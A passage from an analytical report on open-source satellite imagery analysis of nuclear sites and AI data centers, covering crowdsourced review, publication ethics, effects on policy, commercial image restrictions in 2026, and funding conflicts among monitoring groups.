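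CSIS has also changed the Sakkanmol study. According to a note dated June 5, 2024, the authors modified a sentence "slightly for clarity." In the current wording, the 13 sites include retired bases and support facilities, but the overview still describes them all as operating bases. The note doesn't give the old wording, so readers can't tell from it how much the claim changed.

### Showing the images to a crowd

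In 2016 the James Martin Center launched Geo4Nonpro, a website designed to get many people to examine the same satellite images. Users could compare images of a suspected weapons site from different dates and attach comments, called pins, to what they saw. In *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!*, Hanham (2016) wrote that she wanted rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists to take part, as well as the usual policy experts. The center's own analysts would study each site separately to see whether the crowd did better.

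The center invited 526 experts, and 237 joined. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of them did little. Homs, a chemical weapons site in Syria, got one pin. Barzah, another Syrian site, got nearly 30, all from one user who claimed to be in high school. A campaign on a North Korean missile factory drew only a handful of pins, although it had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*.

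The best result came from Shahrud, an Iranian missile test site. A new user placed one of their first pins on a fresh scorch mark at what looked like a stand for testing rocket engines. But the task was fairly easy, because the new images covered only a small area where somebody had already found one scorch mark.

The center's staff, rather than the crowd, located the suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, Geo4Nonpro's most famous discovery. The crowd then labeled the entrance, monuments and housing, but those labels didn't help show whether the main hall held centrifuges or machine tools. Geo4Nonpro was useful in this case mainly as a place to publish images that anyone could examine.

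Users also preferred rocket sites, probably because a launch pad is easy to recognize. That is a problem for volunteer review, since ambiguous buildings most need a second opinion. Most of the 2018 case studies describe the pins without scoring them against the center's analysts' work, so they don't show whether the crowd did better. The project ended in 2020, after more than 20 campaigns (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020)).

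### How often would two analysts agree?

Separate groups sometimes reach the same answer. In 2015 the James Martin Center located a North Korean missile base at Yeongjeo-dong from a defector's description, and Allison Puccioni identified it independently for Jane's, according to Arms Control Wonk. One case doesn't show how often groups agree, and people are more likely to write about analysts who agreed on a site than about analysts who dropped one.

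A proper test would give several trained analysts the same images, some of secret plants and some of ordinary factories, and keep them from talking to each other. It should measure how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two analysts each flagged 10 percent of buildings at random, they would both flag the same building 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass over it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82 percent of the buildings without any skill.

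Agreement also means little if the analysts rely on the same source. CSIS found that press reports and defectors had named more than 65 places as North Korean missile bases, and cut the number to between 15 and 20. One reason for the excess was "circular verification," CSIS's term for sources that seem to confirm a claim but are repeating one another.

### When an accurate finding could do harm

Even when a finding is true, an analyst has to decide whether to publish it, and better review doesn't help with that decision. In July 2019 the Stanley Center, an American policy organization, and Open Nuclear Network brought analysts, journalists and satellite companies together in Colorado to discuss such decisions. The Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum* reports that most participants had no training in ethics, and that most didn't know of any resources for making these decisions.

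One analyst described getting a satellite image of the Fukushima nuclear plant two days after the 2011 tsunami. The damage looked far worse than the official evacuation zone implied. Publishing the image might have helped residents protect themselves, but it might also have caused panic and hindered rescuers. She had four hours to decide, and sent the image privately to contacts in governments and other organizations.

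Other dilemmas involved weapons. *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (Hanham and Shin, 2020) describes how Hanham studied a photograph of a round device that was supposedly a nuclear warhead. She estimated its size and examined its wires and panels, then decided not to publish her measurements because they might help somebody design a weapon. Engineers in the country that built the device would hardly need her estimate, but engineers elsewhere might learn from it.

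Analysts at the workshop also worried about revealing where troops were. The risk depends on whether the target can move and on who already knows about it. Publishing a convoy's precise location could get people killed. CSIS gave Sakkanmol's coordinates to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimeters, but its tunnels can't move, and US officials told the *Times* that they already had a detailed target list.

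Publishing can also teach a government what to hide. In 2013 North Korea tried to conceal a hot water pipe from its reactor at Yongbyon after the media reported that satellite images showed the pipe in use, according to Puccioni and Ashdown. The case is persuasive because the concealment followed the reports and targeted the same pipe. In a weaker example, David Schmerler of the James Martin Center measured a North Korean nuclear device by using other objects in a photograph of the room. The next warhead photograph showed an otherwise empty room, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether his work was the reason.

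The workshop's participants suggested a code of ethics, a network for reviewing one another's drafts, and an ombudsman to investigate complaints. The review network looks most useful, because it could catch errors before publication. But it would take time, and the participants admitted that analysts have an incentive to publish quickly. A code alone would probably do less, since the workshop's organizers found little evidence that such codes improve behavior. Open Nuclear Network planned to make its code a condition of employment and to have staff and trusted outsiders challenge its analyses before release.

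### The case for publishing anyway

Pollack's strongest argument for publishing is that the 2003 invasion of Iraq gave the public good reason to want a check on official claims about weapons. The Sakkanmol study provided one by letting Americans see for themselves that North Korea's missile bases were still there, at a time when Trump was telling them he had neutralized the North Korean threat. Cha defended the study on similar grounds, saying that governments already knew about the bases but the public didn't.

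Publication also exposes a finding to people the authors would never have thought to ask. Defense One argues that secrecy limits how many people can challenge an intelligence assessment. The contractor who had visited Matiran and the engineer who had built the Hasaka factory had no security clearances, and journalists and analysts found both of them through public argument.

A published mistake can do harm before it is corrected. The Georgetown study of Chinese tunnels led to congressional hearings, and Pentagon officials had to spend time defending estimates that were already right. But because the students had worked from public sources, other outside analysts could trace the mistakes. Similar mistakes in a classified report might have lasted longer.

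38 North raised the hardest objection to answer, which is that even an accurate study can damage fragile negotiations. Delaying publication is a poor remedy because talks with North Korea can last for years, and the public needs to judge them while they are under way. Better wording would have prevented much of the harm from the Sakkanmol study without withholding anything from readers.

### Open and closed estimates of data centers

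Epoch AI publishes its formulas, the spreadsheet behind its error figures and a notebook showing how it estimates the share of the world's computing capacity that its data covers. An engineer who disagrees with its figure for cooling overhead can change it and see how the result changes. This is better than the practice in most of the nuclear cases. Lewis, for example, could not reproduce the Khushab estimate.

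Epoch AI also admits its mistake about the fans at Fairwater, and gives both its original, incorrect figure and the reason for the error. It doesn't say when its analysts found the error, while CSIS dated its edit but left out the old wording. To tell whether an earlier article relied on a bad number, a reader needs both the date and the original claim.

SemiAnalysis's paying customers have money at stake and probably complain about errors, but the public can't see the complaints or the corrections. When the firm publishes a number, such as its count of the chillers at Colossus 2, outsiders can compare it with Epoch AI's.

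AI monitoring has its own equivalents of the word "undeclared." An analyst might call a data center "secret" because the company hasn't announced it, even though the building permit is on a county website. "Unannounced" would be more accurate. An analyst should call a site "hidden" only if there is evidence that the owner tried to hide it, such as a false name on a permit.

Data center owners can also use a published method to learn what to conceal. An owner could move indoors some of the features Epoch AI says it looks for. But the heat from a gigawatt of computers still has to leave the building, and hiding the cooling equipment would be much harder than covering a pipe at Yongbyon.

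### Does a public map help an attacker?

A map of data centers could help someone who wants to damage one. The address adds little, since it is usually public. The greater risk comes from ranking the sites by importance and labeling their equipment. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion in capital costs per gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 is worth about $47 billion. Epoch AI's published image of OpenAI's Abilene site outlines the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines in different colors.

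A government with its own satellites, or the money to buy images, could learn this without the map. A small group with a drone or a rifle would gain more from it, because the group may not know which structures matter. Data centers are also easier to attack than missile bases. At Sakkanmol, banks of rock and earth about 18 to 20 meters high protect the tunnel entrances, while a data center's cooling units and substations usually stand in the open.

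An attack on a data center that appears on a public map is weak evidence that the map helped the attackers, because mapmakers and attackers both focus on the largest sites. The attackers' own plans would be better evidence, as would a pattern of attacks on mapped sites but not on equally prominent unmapped ones.

Blurring the locations would not protect the big sites. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi when it knew only the county, and an attacker could do the same. Being selective about labels makes more sense. Readers need to see the cooling units to check the count, but they rarely need to know which piece of electrical equipment would shut down the whole site if it failed. An analyst who notices such a weak point could tell the operator privately, much as the Fukushima analyst sent her image to people who could act on it.

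## Tracing the effect on policy

A group that publishes satellite images usually hopes a government will act on them, and may later claim that one did. The claim is more believable if an official cited the finding, if an inspection or a vote followed it, or if the country in the images changed what it was doing. But officials like to cite evidence for decisions they have already made, and an inspection that follows a report may have been planned months before the report came out.

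The effect of a published satellite image on policy is hard to trace, mainly because governments with spy satellites often knew about the site already. In that case the image gives them no new information, but it lets their spokesmen discuss the site publicly without referring to classified photographs. Publication therefore changes what a government says, but not necessarily what it knows or decides.

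### A tour of Tuwaitha

In 2002 GlobalSecurity.org posted a commercial image of new construction at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center southeast of Baghdad. Iraq's foreign ministry showed the image at a press conference and denied that Tuwaitha had a military purpose. Iraqi officials then led Western journalists on a carefully controlled tour of parts of the site. Brown, in *Spy Photos That Made History*, calls this the first time a nongovernmental group used commercial images to influence a country believed to be illegally pursuing weapons of mass destruction.

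Brown worked for GlobalSecurity.org, so he was praising his own group. Still, the link is unusually clear because the Iraqis displayed the image they were responding to. They also faced other pressure that September, when the British prime minister, Tony Blair, publicly cited an IAEA report of activity at Iraq's former nuclear weapons sites.

GlobalSecurity.org's image did influence Iraq, but the tour was a small concession and did not stop the invasion six months later. The suspicion that the new buildings were part of a bomb program also turned out to be wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991.

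### Did the images open Natanz?

The Institute makes broader claims. In their 2018 review, Albright and colleagues wrote that groups like theirs had affected government policies and public debate. They also said satellite imagery had helped the IAEA build its case for inspecting suspect sites and had improved assessments of countries' nuclear capabilities.

Natanz is a good test because the dates are well documented. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*.

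| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14, 2002 | An Iranian opposition group describes Natanz and Arak, and the US State Department declines to comment |
| September 2002 | The head of the IAEA asks Iran about both sites, and Iran agrees to a visit later that year |
| Shortly before December 12 | Iran postpones the visit until February |
| December 12, 2002 | CNN shows the Institute's images |
| December 13, 2002 | The State Department accuses Iran of building secret nuclear sites |
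| February 21–22, 2003 | IAEA officials visit Iran and see Natanz |

Iran had agreed to let inspectors in three months before the images appeared, so the images did not persuade it to do so. The IAEA says it had asked Iran about media reports from August, the month of the opposition group's press conference. Albright and Hinderstein themselves wrote in December that the agency wanted to visit the sites. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the next day, "This is not a surprise to us," according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003).

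The publicity may have made it harder for Iran to postpone the visit again. The visit took place a few days earlier than the IAEA had announced. But Iran may have kept to the month it had already offered, and nobody has produced evidence that the images affected its decision.

The Institute's claim about public debate is much stronger. In August, a State Department spokesman refused to discuss the sites because they involved intelligence matters. The day after the CNN broadcast, his colleague Richard Boucher described both sites at length and said Iran had tried to "harden and bury" Natanz. According to VOA's *State Department* (2002), the department said the photographs "reinforce already-grave" concerns. That wording suggests the images gave the government evidence to cite but did not change its assessment.

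In a 2009 article, the political communication scholars Sean Aday and Steven Livingston gave groups like the Institute more credit. *A fragile transparency* (Witjes and Olbrich, 2017) summarizes the article as showing how the images were used to pressure the Bush administration into admitting what it knew about Iran's program. "Pressure" seems too strong, since Boucher sounded glad of the chance to talk.

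Talking openly did not get the United States everything it wanted. Boucher argued that the two sites should persuade Russia to stop building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, but twelve days later Russia's atomic energy minister promised in Tehran to speed up the work.

The inspection had more effect than the images. A US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program* said IAEA officials were surprised at how advanced the plant was. Iran told the agency that it planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges. It also agreed to report new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them, whereas under the old rule it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

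In February 2003 the Institute for Science and International Security described its own part more modestly than it did in 2018. It credited the IAEA with determining that Natanz was an enrichment plant, and said its own images had given the public a first look at the sites. In a more independent account in Defense One, a Stanford colleague of Siegfried Hecker credits outside groups with identifying the function, size and capacity of Natanz, and with debunking Kim Jong Un's claim of a successful submarine missile test in 2016. These achievements in analysis don't by themselves show an effect on policy, because a government can ignore a correct analysis.

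### Khushab and the vote on India

The Institute published its estimate of Pakistan's second reactor at Khushab on July 24, 2006, while Congress was considering a deal to give India access to American civilian nuclear technology. Dawn reported that diplomatic observers thought the timing significant because the report raised fears of an arms race in South Asia. Opponents of the deal could now argue that Pakistan was preparing to build 50 bombs a year and that India would want to keep up.

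If the report changed any votes, it changed too few to block the deal. Two days later the House of Representatives voted 359 to 68 for a bill to allow it. The Senate passed its own version in November by 85 to 12.

The report got the White House to confirm that the reactor existed. On the day it came out, the spokesman Tony Snow said, "We have been aware of these plans," and urged Pakistan not to use the reactor for weapons. The public thus learned of a reactor that the US government had known about but not announced. But the Institute's power estimate was probably at least ten times too high, so the report made public assessments of Pakistan's capabilities less accurate for a while.

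### Chinese silos and the size of the American arsenal

After outside analysts announced the second Chinese silo field in July 2021, US Strategic Command tweeted that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along." Few officials have described the effect of publication so plainly. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* notes that such revelations once came almost entirely from governments.

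The silos soon became part of the argument over how many nuclear weapons the United States needs. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile of warheads, which it put in the low 200s, to at least double within a decade. In November 2021 it forecast at least 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon has its own satellites, so it probably didn't need the think tanks' images to change its forecast, but the images made the new forecast easier for outsiders to believe.

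In January 2023 Strategic Command told Congress that China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, responded that the United States should increase its own capabilities. But an empty silo counts as a launcher, and the United States still had several times as many warheads as China.

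Jeffrey Lewis had suggested in 2021 that China might be planning a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to destroy them all. If so, the silos would point to a modest increase in Chinese warheads rather than a huge one. Both sides accepted that the silos were there but disagreed about how many missiles would go into them, which the images of the construction sites could not show.

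### What officials cited about Iran

Before the June 2025 war, governments relied mainly on evidence from inspectors. The IAEA's board voted on June 12 that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations, after an agency report on undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, an amount nobody could have measured from commercial satellite images.

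Satellite images became more useful once there was bomb damage to assess. Albright and Faragasso studied high-resolution images of the main nuclear sites and concluded in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge enrichment program. On June 25 the White House quoted that conclusion in a statement attacking news reports about a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months.

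The White House clearly cited outside analysts here, but it was defending a position President Trump had already taken. It left out the Institute's warning that Iran still had enriched uranium and uninstalled centrifuges. The two assessments differed partly because they addressed different questions. A country can lose its enrichment plants and still have enough uranium and spare centrifuges to start again at a small site.

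Satellite images let anyone see the holes that American bombs had made in the mountain at Fordow, but they did not show the centrifuges underneath or where the enriched uranium had gone. *The Glass Battlefield*, a brief from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank that strongly supports Israel, overstates this when it says that images "rendered the battlefield transparent to a global audience."

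In early 2026, images from Planet showed new roofs over bombed buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. According to UNB's *Satellite images show new activity at Iran nuclear sites amid protest tensions*, analysts thought Iran might be using the roofs to hide the recovery of material. The war resumed a few weeks later, in February. That timing is weak evidence that the images caused the war to resume, especially since the governments involved had their own satellites over the same buildings.

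On November 26, 2026, Trump said that if the United States attacked Iran again, it would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain." Cook reports that in the same remarks he said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there. CSIS had reported in September that road activity at the mountain was higher in 2026 than in previous years. Trump may have meant a shorter period, or nuclear work rather than construction. Either way, since he said little was happening at the site, a new report of construction was not his reason for threatening it. Outside analysts may have contributed mainly by making the mountain well known.

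### Whom do the analysts watch?

Nina Witjes and Philipp Olbrich offer the most developed scholarly criticism of this work. In 2014 and 2015 they interviewed 13 people in the United States, eight of them nongovernmental image analysts. They argue that a satellite image looks like plain fact, although most people can't interpret one. A viewer sees gray squares until an analyst adds arrows and captions, and then finds it hard to see anything else.

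They cite a study by Kathleen Vogel of the images that American officials showed the UN Security Council as evidence of biological weapons. Many people saw the images on television or in newspapers, but very few could judge whether they showed what the officials said. Newspaper readers were in the same position with the metal ring at Khushab.

Witjes and Olbrich also found that outside analysts focus largely on places that matter to US security. This is broadly right, but they studied American analysts, who were likely to focus on American concerns, and the Institute also watches India, Pakistan and Israel. Satellite images also add the most in closed countries, where there are few other ways to see what is happening.

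Bias in how governments respond may matter more. The State Department embraced the images of Natanz within a day, while the Bush administration disputed the report on Khushab, which embarrassed an ally. But the Institute was right about Natanz and wrong about the size of the Khushab reactor, so these two cases can't show how much politics affected the response. A better test would be how a government responds to an accurate finding that embarrasses an ally.

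*Transparency from Space?* (Olbrich 2020), a thesis based on more than 50 interviews, calls this kind of monitoring "forced transparency" because the country being watched has not agreed to it. It discusses how such countries adapt and how analysts can themselves become part of a security threat. The roofs at Natanz may be one such adaptation.

Analysts of AI data centers started with sites in the United States, including all 13 in Epoch AI's first database. The clearest case of images affecting a data center also involves an American company.

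### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1. The company had applied for a permit for 15 and had not yet received it. xAI and local officials had said that turbines on site for less than a year didn't need a permit.

In July the county health department granted the permit for 15 turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. xAI removed about two-thirds of the turbines within six months, but some would have gone even without the photographs. In May the local chamber of commerce, which supported the project, had said that about half of them would be removed once a new substation was running. The permit also made it legal to run turbines that the campaigners wanted shut down.

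The lawsuit that followed is about a second xAI power plant, which supplies Colossus 2 from just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines there would be exempt from permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

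The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. It said in its complaint that the company had at least 27 turbines at Southaven by then, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

The federal government sided with xAI. In June the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's suit as a plaintiff so that it could dismiss the case (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not end the case on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

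On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the Clean Air Act gave the NAACP the right to sue (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). She also ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, and told it that the US military relies on the company's Grok model for targeting (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

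The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. That is a serious sum even for a site worth about $47 billion, though courts can impose much less than the maximum.

### Why a turbine count goes further than a chip count

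The photographs in Memphis were useful because a law already required permits for some turbines. An agency was responsible for enforcing it, and anyone could compare the number of turbines in a photograph with the number in the permit application. If the agency did nothing, a private group could sue. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such lawsuits an "essential backstop." Earthjustice represents the NAACP and so has an interest in saying this, but at Southaven the judge did not accept the company's argument, although the state regulator had.

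The count doesn't have to be exact to show a violation, because a single turbine that needed a permit and didn't have one would be enough. Cleanview's estimate of 59 turbines for Colossus 2 was about twice the minimum in the NAACP's complaint, a difference that could affect the penalties.

An estimate of computing capacity is usually not tied to any law. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei's Horinger site had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch's figures that month put Horinger's IT power at about 18 percent of Colossus 2's, so Huawei was getting less than half as much computing from each megawatt.

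Governments use Epoch AI's work. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which 30 countries backed, drew on Epoch's figures for the computing power used to train AI models. But no official seems to have publicly cited the Horinger estimate in the month after its publication.

If officials do cite it, they could use it to support opposite policies. Someone who favors restricting chip exports to China could say the restrictions are working. An opponent could say China is so far behind that selling it some chips would do little harm. A third person could point out that seven percent of Colossus 2 is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the world's leading data centers in mid-2024, and say China is only two or three years behind. All three would be relying heavily on one site, which may not be typical of China.

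In October 2023 President Biden made estimates of computing capacity legally relevant by ordering companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second for training AI. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under such a rule, an outside estimate of 300,000 H100-equivalents at an unreported site would have given officials a good reason to question the owner. An estimate of 110,000 would have been much less useful, because the owner might have had nothing to report. With an error of a factor of 1.4, Epoch AI's usual margin for power alone, the true figure could be between about 79,000 and 154,000.

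## Keeping access to images, funding and independence

Outside analysts depend on companies to sell them images and on donors or customers to pay for their time. They can lose either suddenly. In 2018 a South Korean government body stopped funding the institute that hosted 38 North, and in April 2026 Planet stopped supplying images of Iran at the US government's request.

### What an image costs

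The Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, a 25-square-kilometer scene costs $375, about what an archived one cost in 2015. The European company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026).

One image of each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $37,000 at $375 a scene, and monthly images would cost about $446,000 a year. A well-funded nonprofit could afford that, but volunteers could not. The very sharp images that Epoch AI prefers may cost more.

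The small number of sellers is a bigger problem than the price. The federation lists three common sources of paid high-resolution images: Airbus and two American companies, Planet and Vantor. Vantor used to be called Maxar, which had absorbed DigitalGlobe, the company that took the first public image of Natanz. Epoch AI's published images of data centers come from Airbus through a reseller, Apollo Mapping.

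### Requests that companies rarely refuse

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a government license. The license lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control." CJR explains that such an order is hard to challenge as a violation of press freedom because it applies to a satellite company, not a newspaper. In 2020 the government narrowed the power and promised to restrict only the "smallest area" and only "for the shortest period necessary."

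By May 2026 the US government had never formally used shutter control, because it had easier ways to get the same result. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2026 the government asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. Companies can refuse, but the government is their biggest customer, as the researcher Ollie Ballinger points out in Ballinger and Toombs (2026), *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*. The 2020 limits also seem not to cover voluntary cooperation, since they apply to orders.

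A 1996 law separately bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than what foreign companies sell. The government relaxed the limit in 2020, from 2 meters to 40 centimeters according to KeepTrack, a website about satellites. Two meters is slightly coarser than the 1.8 meters that Hui Zhang had found good enough to identify the major kinds of nuclear plant, so anyone studying Israel's reactor at Dimona had a reason to buy from foreign companies. French satellites had been producing much sharper images for years before the limit changed.

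Ukraine lost access in 2025 for a different reason. The US government had been sharing commercial images it had bought, and it temporarily stopped when President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. Ukraine could still look for other suppliers. An outside group that gets free images through somebody else's contract could also lose access if the contract holder stops sharing.

### What the companies withheld in 2026

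The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. Planet tightened its rules three times in the next five weeks, and later the European Union delayed some free images. Most of the details in the table are from CJR. The others are from Arana's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), Shakil (2026) of Reuters, a decision by the Council of the EU (2026), and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

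| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Whose idea |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet holds new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days | Planet's, by its own account |
| March 10 | Planet extends the delay to two weeks and adds all of Iran | Planet's, after talks with experts inside and outside government |
| April 4 | Planet withholds images indefinitely, going back to about March 9 | the US government's |
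| July 13 | The EU delays Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours | the US government's |
| By November 30 | Planet is limiting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon | the US government's |

Planet had lifted its earlier restrictions by the start of July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). During the indefinite hold, it had released some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

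Vantor limited who could order new images or buy old ones. It had less to change, because it had long refused to distribute images of American and allied bases, according to Space War. Its spokesman told CJR that the company had received no explicit request from Washington, while Planet told customers that the government had asked every provider. Either one account is wrong or the government was less explicit with Vantor.

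The restrictions may soon have a firmer legal basis. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on December 2 that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry.

### Were the restrictions justified?

Planet said it wanted to keep Iran from using the company's images to target American and allied troops and civilians. That concern is reasonable, and fresh images could also show Iran whether its missiles had hit. But CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it acquired in 2024. The United States also imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images.

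Sam Lair of the James Martin Center told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold did. He guessed that the real reason for the hold was embarrassment over what outside analysts had revealed, such as evidence that the United States had probably bombed a girls' school. No direct evidence supports that guess. His argument about the delay is stronger, because ships and troops can move in two weeks and an enemy can already find buildings in older images.

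### Working without daily images

Analysts turned to European, South American and Asian satellites, often through resellers. The investigative group Bellingcat mapped damage with free radar data from Sentinel-1. The *Washington Post* used images Iran had released of damaged American bases. Reporters checked whether the images were genuine by comparing them with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites. They also found ten damaged structures that did not appear in Iran's images.

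That is impressive work, but it depended on Iran wanting people to see the damage, and Iran would not release images of a secret centrifuge plant.

Nuclear analysts mainly lost frequent images. Lair said the core problem was "cadence and revisit rate rather than quality" (Hvylya). Outside analysts still reported that Iran was repairing its Parchin complex by June. But the Institute for Science and International Security could date the first clearing at Behjatabad to within five days because it had frequent images from December 2025, before the war. If Iran had cleared the land in April 2026 and the companies had never released the missing images, the institute might have been able to date the clearing only to within months.

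### Who pays the nuclear analysts

Foundations pay for much of the nuclear analysis. For example, the Carnegie Corporation of New York supported a week-long course in July 2025 where the Federation of American Scientists trained more than two dozen analysts, according to the federation's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest private donors, announced in 2021 that it would stop making nuclear grants. A group that loses such a donor has to shrink or find money elsewhere, perhaps from a government.

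38 North's experience in 2018 shows the risk of relying on government money. Its host, the US-Korea Institute at Johns Hopkins University, received most of its budget from a research body funded by the South Korean government. The institute's leaders said Seoul was trying to force out their director. South Korean officials said they wanted better accounting for the money. The funding stopped and the institute closed, but 38 North had its own foundation grants and moved to the Stimson Center.

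Critics also argue that donors influence what think tanks recommend. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that CSIS had promoted looser rules for exporting drones, which would have helped one of its donors, the drone maker General Atomics. The CSIS researcher involved denied that this was lobbying. Although the case didn't involve satellite images, it gave people a reason to ask who benefits when CSIS reports on a missile base. Knowing the donors doesn't settle whether a finding is true. The South Korean president's office, for example, confirmed CSIS's finding that Sakkanmol was a missile base.

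A group's policy positions can raise the same suspicion. David Albright, who heads the Institute, co-chaired a 2013 report that called for tougher sanctions on Iran. Another co-chair was Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a leading advocate of such sanctions. The Institute describes itself as nonpartisan, and its record doesn't perfectly fit either that description or the suspicion. It greatly overestimated the Khushab reactor, but in 2025 it saw no acceleration at Pickaxe Mountain when CSIS thought the pace had picked up.

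Analysts also depend on the people who give them tips, because those people choose the site and the timing. The Iranian opposition group wanted to damage Iran's government both when it described Natanz and when it made its false claim about Matiran. Analysts can test a tip, but they can't easily correct for tips they never received. If governments and exiles mainly offer information about America's adversaries, groups that already tend to watch those countries will watch them even more.

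### Who pays the people watching AI

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been a major funder of Epoch AI, which estimates Anthropic's computing capacity. The grantmaker's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Nobody seems to have shown that this connection affected an estimate, but it would still matter to a reader comparing Anthropic with its rivals.

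Epoch AI's most criticized conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems for measuring AI models. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 but did not disclose the funding until December, when OpenAI announced a high score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems.

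This is a serious precedent for monitoring data centers. If an operator paid for a study of its own site under a similar contract, readers would not know to look for a conflict of interest.

The Federation of American Scientists is more open about its data center report. It discloses that the author has a tie to Epoch AI and that a fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research center, paid for the work. Open Philanthropy has also funded GovAI, so the small community that studies data centers shares donors as well as people.

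Some of SemiAnalysis's customers build the data centers it tracks or supply chips for them, so they have reason to want certain projects to look large or on schedule. Investors who pay for the same data want accurate numbers, which provides some protection against bias.

### When the sites are American

Most of the largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, and so are Planet, Vantor and many of the analysts. If the United States joined an international agreement on AI, it would have power over the companies whose images outsiders might use to check its compliance.

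The government's requests have extended beyond foreign war zones. Рудич (2026) reports in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* that a *New York Times* investigation found similar gaps in images of Edwards Air Force Base in California. Apollo Mapping, Epoch AI's reseller, told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, dated October 6, 2026, that it could not deliver high-resolution images for some zones, mostly in the Middle East but also in Europe and North America. It added that the zones had recently shrunk a lot.

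An air base is a much more obvious military secret than a commercial data center, and no one has publicly reported a gap in satellite images over a data center in the United States. But xAI has told a court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting. A government that wanted to restrict images of the computers running Grok could use the same argument.

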